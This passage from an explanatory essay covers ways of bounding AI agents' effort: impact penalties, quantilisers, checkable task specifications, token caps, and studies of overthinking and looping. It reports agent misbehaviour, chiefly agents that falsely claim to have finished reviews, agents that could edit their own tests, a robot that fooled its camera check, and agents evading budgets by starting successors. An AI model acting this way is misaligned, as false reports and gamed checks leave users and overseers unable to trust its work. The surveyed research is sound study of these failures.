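| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent saved a vase from falling off a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to break |
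| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe |

On a scale from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. With the wrong baseline, the score could fall to 0, so a badly designed penalty could be worse than none. Even the stepwise baseline can miss side effects. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes, so an agent driving a car would not be penalised for spilling coffee inside it.

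Every penalty of this kind makes inaction attractive, and *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) shows when an agent will choose inaction over finishing its task. The paper's penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other, randomly chosen goals, compared with doing nothing at that step, so doing nothing always has no penalty. In the paper's gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of the other goals. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly 1 after scaling, and the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. At the usual setting of λ = 0.67, the net reward was 0.33. With λ above 1 it was negative, and the agent never reached the goal.

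Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. Early failures are then stalls rather than runaways, so this approach is sensible when a stall does little harm. Their penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so in principle it would apply to an agent that acquires a thousand machines, even if nobody thought to penalize that specifically.

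An agent can also satisfy a penalty in ways that nobody wants. One example on Arbital is freezing everything within reach so that nothing changes. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that builds a house and then keeps the owner out, because someone living there would affect the world.

Side effects are common among current agents, even successful ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Penalties help, but they also make agents less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), AI agents could do each other favours, some of which risked harming a team that wasn't present. A penalty reduced the share of those risky favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted fewer requests (70.5%, down from 77.5%), and the success rate of the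 agents asking for help fell by the same amount. Automatic checks that reported errors caused by earlier actions seemed instead to help agents keep doing favours in safer ways.

### Choosing at random among the better plans

A quantiliser chooses randomly from the top-ranked actions instead of looking for the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the design. The quantiliser starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person doing the same job would take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top fraction q, measured by base probability. It then picks one of these at random, and actions with a higher base probability are more likely to be picked.

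This gives a guarantee about costs that the designer never thought of. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The actions it keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. For those actions Q(a) = D(a)/q, and for the rest Q(a) = 0. (An action on the borderline gets something in between.) So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action, and no cost is negative, then

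expected cost = sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ sum of D(a)c(a)/q = (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Take q = 0.01, which makes the factor 100. Suppose that one in 100,000 human attempts at a job starts a runaway process costing $10,000, and the others have no hidden cost. The expected hidden cost of a human attempt is 10 cents. A quantiliser that picks from the top 1% triggers the runaway at most once in 1,000 attempts, so its expected hidden cost is at most $10. If the attempt that starts the runaway has the highest score, a maximiser chooses it every time, at a hidden cost of $10,000 per attempt.

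The same limit applies to success. If one in 1,000 random draws from the base distribution solves the task, this quantiliser solves it at most one time in ten. Taylor and colleagues consider this the main difficulty, because the base distribution must be safe to draw from at random and also contain enough good solutions in its top 1%.

The guarantee also covers only one choice. If an agent quantilises each step separately with q = 0.01, a given three-step sequence can become up to a million times as likely as under the base distribution, because the factors of 100 multiply. Over 400 steps, the bound is useless. To keep the original bound, the agent would have to choose a whole plan at once, but an agent that reacts to test results can't write its whole plan in advance.

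Delegation is another weak spot. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a quantiliser has no special reason to remain one when it improves itself or builds new agents. MIRI replies that a quantiliser may avoid handing its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. This is less reassuring for coding agents, which routinely start sub-agents.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested the idea in three simulated games, using recordings of human play as the base distribution. In each game, the agent's score differed from what the designer wanted. In video pinball, for example, an agent can trap the ball between two bumpers and earn points indefinitely without really playing. Agents that maximised the given score did badly by the designer's measure in all three games, and the quantilisers did better. But imitating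 the human players worked slightly better than quantilising in two of the games. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation only in the third, which involved a hopping robot.

Carey proves that the guarantee holds if actions can be worse than they look by any amount but better than they look only by a limited amount. Without a limit on hidden benefits, only pure imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* explains that adding a bonus for ordinary behaviour to a maximiser doesn't help, because the agent still settles on a single action, which may be the one with the hidden harm.

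### A test, a deadline and permission to fail

Someone who uses a commercial agent usually can't change how it weighs plans, but can write the task so that its end doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. *The advantage of not being open-ended*, an essay on a discussion site, recommends a finite budget and completion criteria that a computer can always check. Its example of a bad instruction is "Improve this chess program as much as you can." The agent might decide to improve its own programming ability first, and it would be hard to predict how long it would spend on that.

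The essay's better version allows 10,000 processor cycles for writing a plan and 10,000,000 for carrying it out, with a pause for approval in between. It has both failures in milder form. The goal is still to make the program as good as possible, so the agent has no reason to stop before the budget runs out. The pause has no time limit, so the agent stalls if nobody answers. A commenter objects that an agent with an open-ended goal would also look for ways around the budget, such as running a successor on another computer or persuading the user to change the limit. The commenter thinks the goal itself should need only limited resources.

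A specification that meets these objections might look like this, with made-up numbers:

| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Improve the chess program as much as you can | Solve at least 900 of 1,000 hidden puzzles, with one second for each |
| Check | The agent decides | A separate server runs the puzzles; the agent can't read or change them and may submit three versions |
| Side effects | Not mentioned | The server rejects any version that changes files outside the chess program |
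| Budget | Whatever the account allows | One sum covering the agent, its sub-agents and every machine they start |
| Deadline | None | 5pm on Friday, including any wait for approval |
| If the goal is out of reach | Keep trying | Return the best version with the answer "not done", its score and the main obstacle |

The check has to be outside the agent because an agent can meet its own measure of success without doing the task. In a discussion on Arbital, a commenter retells a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn about a robot learning to put a block into a slot. The robot held the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot, although it was far away. Adding data on the position of the robot's joints fixed the problem. A coding agent that can edit its own tests can make a job look finished even more easily.

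An outside check also keeps an agent from working endlessly to remove small doubts, as the broom does. The run ends when the server reports a pass, even if the agent still thinks there is a small chance that the program is faulty. If the server passes a faulty program, the run ends too early, so the test has to be reliable enough to treat its result as final. The test also has to limit the number of attempts, because a faulty program with a 5% chance of passing by luck on each try has a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries.

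The answer "not done" matters when the test is too hard. Without it, the agent can only keep trying or pretend to have succeeded. How attractive the answer should be is again a question of price. Suppose a verified pass scores 1, an honest "not done" scores r, and another attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. Trying again is worthwhile only if

p × (1 − r) > c.

With c = 0.05 and r = 0.2, the agent should continue as long as its chance of success is above 6.25%. With r = 0.95, no chance of success is high enough, and the agent gives up at once. With r = 0, honestly reporting failure scores no better than a false claim of success that the server catches, so the agent loses nothing by making the false claim. "Not done" should therefore score clearly higher than a false claim and clearly lower than success.

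Some jobs, such as answering a company's support email, have no natural end. An operator can divide them into pieces that end, for example by starting a new run each night for the messages that arrived that day. Each run has its own test and deadline, and any message it can't answer is marked "not done" and goes to a person the next morning.

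## Deciding how much computing a task is worth

Setting a price per bucket, or a budget for improving a chess program, requires an estimate of what more computing would achieve. For a single step, that means comparing its expected benefit with the computing it would use. An operator with a thousand runs a day can't do this for every step, and usually sets one cap based on records of earlier runs.

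### When another step is worth taking

Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, define the expected value of computation. In the simplest case it is

value of computation = expected improvement in the result − cost of the extra computing.

Computing for longer also delays action. Their example is a program that advises on a 75-year-old intensive-care patient who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure, she needs a ventilator quickly. If she is only in mild distress, putting her on one unnecessarily could lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program can keep refining its estimate of the probability of respiratory failure, but if she is in failure, the delay makes treatment less effective.

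A better estimate is useful only if it could change the decision. Suppose the ventilator is the better choice when the probability of failure is above 30%. If the estimate is now 80% and more computing could only move it to between 70% and 90%, the program should stop and recommend the ventilator. If the estimate is 35% and could still fall to 10%, more computing may be worth the delay.

A coding agent can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop checking its work. Suppose a review costs $3 and has a 10% chance of finding a bug that would otherwise cost $200. The review is worth $20 − $3 = $17. A second review might have only a 1% chance of finding a $200 bug that the first one missed, which makes it worth $2 − $3 = −$1, so the agent should skip it.

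### Steps that pay only together

The simplest way to apply the rule is to treat each step as if it were the last. Suppose a task takes two steps that use 2 units of computing each. Together they produce a result worth 10 units, but the first step alone produces nothing. An agent that looks one step ahead values the first step at 0 − 2 = −2, so it never starts, and it ends with 0. An agent that looks two steps ahead values the pair at 10 − 4 = 6. The first agent has stalled, although it followed its rule correctly and never hit a limit.

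*On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) used this one-step rule to decide which moves a program for the board game Othello should examine. The program soundly beat a standard search method while examining significantly fewer positions, even though Russell and Wefald showed that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general". According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the rule is optimal when each computation improves the result less than the one before, but otherwise leads to too little deliberation. That condition held for the broom's buckets but not for the repair of the failing tests.

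Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, model an agent that runs simulations before choosing among several options. Each simulation subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's utility. They prove that whenever the one-step rule favours another simulation, so does the best possible rule, but the reverse isn't true. An operator can therefore use the one-step rule to prevent excessive computing, though some tasks will stop too early or never start.

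Horvitz and colleagues' own stopping condition avoids the problem because the agent stops only when the value of computation is negative for every possible amount of further computing, which in the example includes two steps.

Real tasks can also fail. Suppose the two steps produce the result worth 10 only with probability q. If the agent can't tell how things are going until the end, it pays 4 for an expected return of 10q, so it should start only if q is above 40%. If the first step shows whether the second will work, the agent can give up halfway, and its expected gain is

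−2 + q × (10 − 2),

which is positive whenever q is above 25%. An early test of whether a plan will work therefore makes riskier projects worth starting. This is a good reason to fund a large task in stages.

### Working out when to stop also costs computing

Looking further ahead gives better decisions but takes more computing. Hay and colleagues analyse a choice between an option of known value and one with an unknown success rate, where results are worth between 0 and 1 and each simulation subtracts c from the final value. The best possible rule never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c = 0.001. To find that rule, a program has to work through every combination of successes and failures that could occur along the way, about 31,000 cases. The work grows with the square of 1/c, so halving c roughly quadruples it. Computing the rule is acceptable if each simulation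 takes an hour but wasteful if it takes a millisecond.

Coding agents have a similar problem. Suppose a harness prompts the model before every step to decide whether to continue. For the median step in Zhu and colleagues' records, re-reading the history for this check would cost 2.4 cents at the cached price for Claude Opus 5.5, while the step itself costs about 3.2 cents, so the checks would raise the bill by roughly three quarters. Checking every twentieth step would add only about 4%, but a failing run could continue for up to 19 more steps before the next check.

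Hay and colleagues also derive a limit that is much easier to calculate. On average, the best possible agent runs no more simulations than

value of perfect information / cost of one simulation.

The value of perfect information is how much better the choice would be if the agent knew the right answer. If that is worth $50 and each simulation costs 10 cents, the agent should run no more than 500 simulations on average, however it chooses them. This limit is for agents that gather evidence before making a choice, so it doesn't directly apply to agents that build something.

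The limit holds only on average, and a single run can exceed it for good reasons. In another of Hay and colleagues' examples, one option succeeds half the time and the other succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time. When the simulated successes and failures cancel out, the agent knows no more than it did at the start, and another simulation is worth as much as the first one was. Because this can happen repeatedly, the agent may use more computing than the decision was worth without making a mistake at any step. A fixed cap will therefore sometimes stop even a perfect agent.

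Horvitz and colleagues suggest doing the compute-heavy analysis in advance and giving the agent a simple rule to follow. Most operators do something like this when they set a cap based on past runs.

### Setting a cap from past runs

Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times a day. On a typical day, 10 runs get stuck in endless loops and use as many tokens as they are allowed. The other 990 are good runs, which use a median of 200,000 tokens, with a 95th percentile of 1 million. Tokens cost $5 per million.

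Assume that the good runs follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of their token count follows a bell curve. Most runs are then fairly small and a few are very large. The 95th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(1,000,000 / 200,000) / 1.645 = 0.978. For any cap,

share of good runs stopped = probability that a standard bell curve exceeds ln(cap / 200,000) / 0.978.

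A cap of 1 million tokens stops 5% of the good runs, or about 50 a day. A cap of 5 million stops about one every two days, so raising the cap avoids about 49 false stops a day. It also lets each of the day's 10 runaways use another 4 million tokens, which adds $200 a day at $5 per million tokens. The higher cap therefore saves money if a false stop costs more than about $4 ($200 / 49).

This calculation ignores the cost of letting the 49 good runs finish. Each needs about 600,000 more tokens, or $3, which raises the break-even point to about $7. The break-even point also depends on which caps are compared. The next table includes both costs, and its last column shows the cost of each false stop avoided by moving up from the next lower cap.

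| Cap (tokens) | Good runs stopped per day | Spent on runaways per day | Chance that a run reaching the cap is good | Cost per false stop avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million | 173 | $25 | 95% | – |
| 1 million | 50 | $50 | 83% | $2 |
| 2 million | 9 | $100 | 48% | $4 |
| 3 million | 3 | $150 | 22% | $12 |
| 5 million | 0.5 | $250 | 5% | $49 |
| 10 million | 0.03 | $500 | 0.3% | about $550 |

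If a false stop costs $10, the best of these caps is 2 million. Raising the cap from 1 million to 5 million would still save money overall, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the first extra million. If a false stop costs $100, the best is 5 million.

A false stop costs the value of the lost result or the cost of getting it some other way, whichever is lower. Good runs longer than 1 million tokens average about 1.6 million, so restarting one costs about $8 if the second run is as long as the first. If a person spends ten minutes finding out what happened, the cost probably doubles. For most office and coding work, a cap of 1 million tokens would therefore be too low here, even though it lets 95% of good runs finish.

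The fourth column is useful for deciding what to do when a run reaches the cap. Five in six runs that reach a cap of 1 million tokens are good, so it makes sense to look at a run before killing it. At a cap of 5 million, 19 in 20 are runaways, so there is less reason to look first.

### What the example leaves out

The largest runs matter most for choosing a cap, but operators know the least about them. The company would see about 15 good runs above 5 million tokens in a month of records, but probably none in a single day. With only a day of records, the table's lower rows would depend almost entirely on the assumption of a lognormal distribution. If very long good runs are more common than that distribution predicts, the table understates the number of false stops at high caps.

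An existing cap makes this worse. If the company has always stopped runs at 1 million tokens, its records contain many runs of exactly 1 million and none above, and the token counts don't reveal which of those runs were about to finish. One remedy is to give a small random sample of runs a much higher cap. With 20 such runs a day, the company would see about one good run beyond 1 million tokens each day and would pay for a runaway about once every five days.

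The example also treats all good runs as equally valuable and all runaways as equally harmful. A run may be long because it is doing the most important job of the day. A runaway may do harm beyond its token bill if it sends emails or holds machines that other work needs. If an agent's main expense is its sandbox, the cap has to be in money or machine time. Grouping tasks by kind helps account for differences in the value of good runs. A company that sets one cap for both small repairs and large rewrites will get a cap that is too loose for the repairs and too tight for the rewrites, so each kind of task should have its own records and cap.

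Finally, in the example, only the cap stops a runaway. If the company can recognise and stop most loops after 300,000 tokens, it can reasonably set a much higher cap, because few runaways will reach it.

### Dividing a budget among tasks

When several tasks share a budget, the next dollar should go wherever it improves the results most. If returns diminish in every task, the best split is the one at which another dollar would buy about the same improvement in each. *Optimal stopping* (2026) describes a tool that applies a similar idea, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built for its tests of AI models. The tool continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

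Spreading computing across tasks fails when each task needs a minimum amount before it produces anything. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an automatic optimiser to improve the instructions of a small language model that does household chores in a text-based simulation. When they split 64 trial runs equally among the four parts of the instructions, each part got 16, which was too few for the optimiser to adopt any change. When they instead used only 32 runs, all on the part that tells the model how to check and correct itself, the success rate on new tasks rose from 64.2% to 76.1%.

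This is the two-step example in practice, with four projects that each received half a step. The lesson is harder to apply than it looks, because Nguyen and colleagues knew which part to give more computing only from having already tested each part alone. Giving the same part all 64 runs produced a smaller gain, to 72.4%, which could have been chance. In a simulated online shop, concentrating the computing on one part made no difference.

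For very repetitive work, one must also decide whether to pay for each item separately or invest first in a cheaper method. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents millions of items to process with a budget of 5 million tokens and 10 hours. One task was to classify how well 2.6 million products matched shoppers' searches. Having Claude Opus 5 answer every item would have cost an estimated $17,273 and scored 0.609 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the same model worked as an agent and built its own cheap classifier, it scored 0.499 for $26. The more expensive method is worth using only if its better answers are worth the extra cost of about two thirds of a cent per item.

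In 31 of 60 runs, the agents did worse than a fixed script that used the same number of tokens labelling examples and training a small model on them. Expensive models weren't reliably better than cheap ones. Averaged over three tasks, with 0 for uninformative answers and 1 for perfect ones, Opus 5 scored 0.421 at $29 per run, GLM 5.3 Flash scored 0.387 at 81 cents, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 0.061 at about $12. An operator with a job like this should try the simple script first and use its score as the minimum that an agent has to beat.

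### When tasks get longer

All of these calculations assume that future runs will resemble past ones, which becomes less true as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this improvement by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

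At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. If people give agents longer tasks as soon as agents can do them, a cap can become too tight within months. Suppose the median good run in the example doubles to 400,000 tokens and the spread stays the same. The 1-million cap then stops 173 good runs a day instead of 50, and the 5-million cap stops five a day instead of one every two days. Because the cap cuts off the longest runs, the company's average spending per run would rise by less than the work had grown, and someone who watched only the bill could easily miss the change.

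The horizon figures are better for deciding how often to update a cap than for choosing its size. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. The time a task takes a human is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for them, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

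Token use need not grow in proportion to the hours a person would need for a task. Re-reading makes long tasks use more tokens than their length suggests, but a newer model may need fewer steps for the same job. The safest approach is to recalculate caps from recent runs every month or two, and whenever the model or the kind of work changes.

AISI found that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer agents, and reports that some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. An agent may score low under an old budget only because the budget was too small.

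However, a run that uses a lot of computing isn't necessarily valuable. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, examined an AI research test that generated almost 13 million tokens, well above the largest cap in the example. The agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, and showed little sign of sustained hypothesis development.

### A run that no ordinary cap would have allowed

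Some projects are so large that past runs are almost no guide to them. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how AI agents completed the first full computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026. Mathematicians have accepted a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, but nobody had written one that a computer could check step by step. The agents wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language for such proofs, and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

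*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the work took one researcher and dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. That is 1,200 times the 5-million cap. The agents used an internal model, so there is no public price for the run. At the $40 per million output tokens listed in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the output alone would cost $240,000. The text the agents read would add to this, perhaps a great deal.

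Whether the run was worth that much depends on who is paying and why. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year, £1 million grant to work on a computer-checked proof of the same theorem, compiled Anthropic's proof and confirmed that it checks. His grant isn't a fair price comparison, since it also pays for additions to Lean's shared library and a guide to the modern proof for human readers. In *FLT* (2026), Buzzard writes that mathematically Anthropic's proof "tells us essentially nothing", because almost everyone already believed the theorem. Its value lies in showing that AI can now check thousands of pages of difficult mathematics in days, which could make reviewing new papers much less painful. Learning what the models can do was probably worth several hundred thousand dollars to Anthropic, which sells them, but a mathematics department that only wanted reassurance about the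 theorem should not have paid that much.

Lean checks each intermediate theorem, which makes it much easier to decide whether to keep funding the project. The operator can measure how much of the proof is finished instead of judging progress by tokens used. The operator can also fund the work in stages, basing each part of the budget on the results of the last. Most large projects, such as writing a research paper, have no such check.

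The project's early attempts failed because the agents lost track of what had already been done and stopped working together effectively, so more money wouldn't have rescued them. Moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proof solved the problem. Martin doesn't say how much the failed attempts cost, but the proof's full cost would include them. Companies also rarely publish large runs that failed, so the published successes are a poor guide to how likely a large run is to succeed.

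In November, a team of 1,000 agents using an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with a third as many output tokens, which would cost about $80,000 at the same price per token. Some of the saving came from the first run, because the agents started with 47 results it had already proved and a list of 60 statements to work through. Hardware was also a limit. When Anthropic ran teams of about 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processor time ran out. It gave each of the 1,000 agents its own virtual machine instead.

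## How well models manage their own effort

In the example of the company choosing a cap, only the cap stopped a runaway. An agent that judged its own effort well would need the cap less, because it would stop when more work no longer helped. Experiments show that current models judge their effort unevenly. They keep reasoning after reaching an answer, give up on good ideas too soon, repeat the same text endlessly, and report unfinished jobs as done.

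### Reasoning past the answer

A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and providers bill for that reasoning too. A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it has reached its answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) measured this in full reasoning texts from five models on five sets of test questions, locating the point in each text where the model settled on its final answer. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point.

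Some of this work is useful because a model's first answer may be wrong. A check that confirms the answer looks unnecessary only in hindsight. The figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on what stopping at the perfect time could save.

Further reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls this harmful overthinking and reports that it is more common on open questions than on multiple-choice ones. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures it by cutting off the reasoning after each step and asking the model for several answers at each cut. Suppose the answers are right 90% of the time after 4,000 tokens, the best result at any cut, but only 80% after all 10,000. The model then spent 60% of its tokens past the best stopping point and lost 10 percentage points of accuracy.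 This method somewhat exaggerates the loss, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck.

An older experiment, *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), gave models questions that lacked a necessary fact. Most of the reasoning models identified early on that the question might have no answer, but few acted on this, and the rest kept reasoning.

### Abandoning good ideas

Underthinking means dropping a promising line of reasoning before working it out. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) first described it in models similar to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024. Some of the early ideas in those models' wrong answers would have led to the right one. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites figures showing that wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched ideas 418% more often. These figures don't prove that switching causes errors, because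 hard questions produce both. *SmartSwitch* (2025) found that premature switching became more common as maths problems got harder.

More recent evidence suggests that abandoned ideas mostly waste tokens. In *ARBOR* (2026), models returned to an abandoned line between a fifth and seven tenths of the time, depending on the task, and usually still reached the answer. Abandoning a finished solution did more harm. Between a sixth and a third of the failed attempts had contained a complete, correct solution, but the model then tried something else, rarely went back, and in most cases gave a wrong answer or ran out of budget. A rule that accepts the first complete solution would make these attempts succeed, but it would also accept wrong solutions that a second try might have corrected.

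### Repeating the same text

Models can also get stuck repeating the same passage until they hit a limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school maths contest. They took 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times.

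All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and smaller ones looped more. The smallest Qwen model looped in 76% of its answers and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Most models also looped more on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. This model was trained on answers from a larger one, QwQ-32B, but looped in 30% of its answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

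Pipis and colleagues explain the gap with a calculation. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four others, so it splits the 70% evenly among the five, at 14% each. Going back, at 30%, is then its most likely choice, so at temperature zero it goes back every time. When the researchers trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, the models looped at low temperatures.

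Raising the temperature breaks most loops, but the student still gives the correct step only a 14% chance, so it usually takes a different one. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B. Pipis and colleagues note that the longer a repetition lasts, the more likely a model is to continue it, which fits the BioBlue runs in which models seemed to extend their own number patterns. Their tests used open models from 2025, so the rates probably don't apply to today's leading agents.

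### Claiming to be finished

A basic agent loop ends when the model writes its closing message, so a model that wrongly says it is done leaves the user with an idle stall that looks like success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The study gave agents built on 12 models five jobs, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Each job had one to four planted defects and required reading a set of files, all of which fitted into the model's context. The study counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

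| Outcome | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Missed files and said so | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Missed files but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, with rates ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew to look further.

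In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or forbade the use of sub-agents. Sub-agents helped the agents cover more files, but when a review with sub-agents was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. One possible explanation, which Smyth and colleagues did not test, is that training rewards reports that look successful, and claiming to have done a tedious job takes much less effort than doing it. They designed the jobs to bring out the behaviour, so the rates are likely to be lower in ordinary work.

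Some false claims look like honest mistakes about what the job was. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done." It had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the proposal it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

Agents also make the opposite error of not reporting that they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move around a simulated world and must report when they reach their goal. InternVL3.5-38B, an open model, reached the goal in 399 attempts but never reported it in 201 of them, mostly wandering on instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times.

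### *Agent in a Bottle*: five million tokens to spend

*Agent in a Bottle*, by Sonthalia and colleagues, is the most detailed test of how agents spend a budget. Agents had 5 million tokens and 10 hours to find an efficient way of processing millions of items. Ten models did three jobs twice each, for 60 runs in total. The jobs were to match products to shoppers' searches, extract details such as a product's material from 4.77 million listings, and detect AI-written text among 5.62 million documents.

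Written tokens counted double, and cached tokens counted as a tenth of a token. The agent could check its remaining budget at any time, and its instructions included a warning that the run would stop when it reached either limit.

Even so, 21 of the 60 runs hit the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file of answers. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for four of the eight. In one run, the model mentioned monitoring the budget, according to a summary of its reasoning, then launched a script that labelled thousands of samples through separate model calls. The budget ran out soon afterwards. Checking the budget between steps does little to prevent overruns when a single step can use the whole budget.

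Sonthalia and colleagues then repeated the 21 runs with the cutoff switched off, although the instructions still stated the budget. Some scores rose sharply:

| Model and job | Average score with the cutoff | Without the cutoff | Compared with answering items one by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, AI-text detection | 0.713 | 0.929 | Higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI-text detection | 0.500 | 0.800 | 86% |
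| GPT-5.6 Sol, product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, search matches | 0.198 | 0.272 | 49% |

In AI-text detection, an agent scores 0.5 for guessing or for submitting nothing. One of Opus 5's two original runs scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.50. The cutoff had ended a good run before it submitted any answers. An agent that saves a rough set of answers early and then improves it would avoid most of this loss.

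Most runs still scored lower than the same model did when it answered a sample of items one by one. Sonthalia and colleagues found that 48 of the 60 runs were clearly below that score with the cutoff, and 47 were with the 21 new runs substituted. Even if the original 48 included all 21 runs that hit the limit, they also included at least 27 of the 39 runs that ended voluntarily, and poor budget tracking can't explain those.

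Some models stopped far too early. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of search matches, saw the first 49 lines and a note that the display had been cut off, and concluded there were only 49 items. It answered those and declared the job complete with 4.95 million tokens left. Others chose a bad method. Sonnet 5 twice ran a small ready-made model over all the product listings without training it for the task, and scored 0.194 and 0.113, compared with 0.444 when it answered directly.

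The comparison is harsh, since answering every item directly would have used hundreds of times as many resources. The new runs also started from scratch rather than continuing the earlier ones, so some of the changes are due to chance.

### Knowing when a run will fail

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested budget awareness separately from task skill. They recorded runs by five models on block-pushing puzzles, search questions, real software bugs and a simulated warehouse. They then showed each model its own runs up to a given step and asked how much more budget it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

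In all 20 combinations of model and task, estimates were too low more often than too high. In runs that ended in failure, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and that rate fell sharply only in the last fifth. Models that were better at the tasks were only slightly better at estimating, with a correlation of about 0.35.

The late warnings were still useful. Stopping each run at the model's first warning that success was impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Suppose 40 of 100 runs fail, at $5 each. If the 64% saving comes with the 4.2-point drop, stopping early saves about $30 for each success lost, so it is worthwhile only when a finished task is worth less than $30.

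This leaves out the cost of asking. If failed runs are 40% of spending, the rule saves at most about a quarter of the bill, and asking before every step of a long coding session would add more than that. The operator would have to ask much less often for the rule to save money.

After training on examples, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly judged whether it could finish a puzzle about 90% of the time, up from 25.5%. It was much less accurate at predicting the resources it would need. Even after further training, its predicted ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another, so an operator can't assume that good estimates on puzzles will carry over to coding.

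### Ways to steer a model's effort

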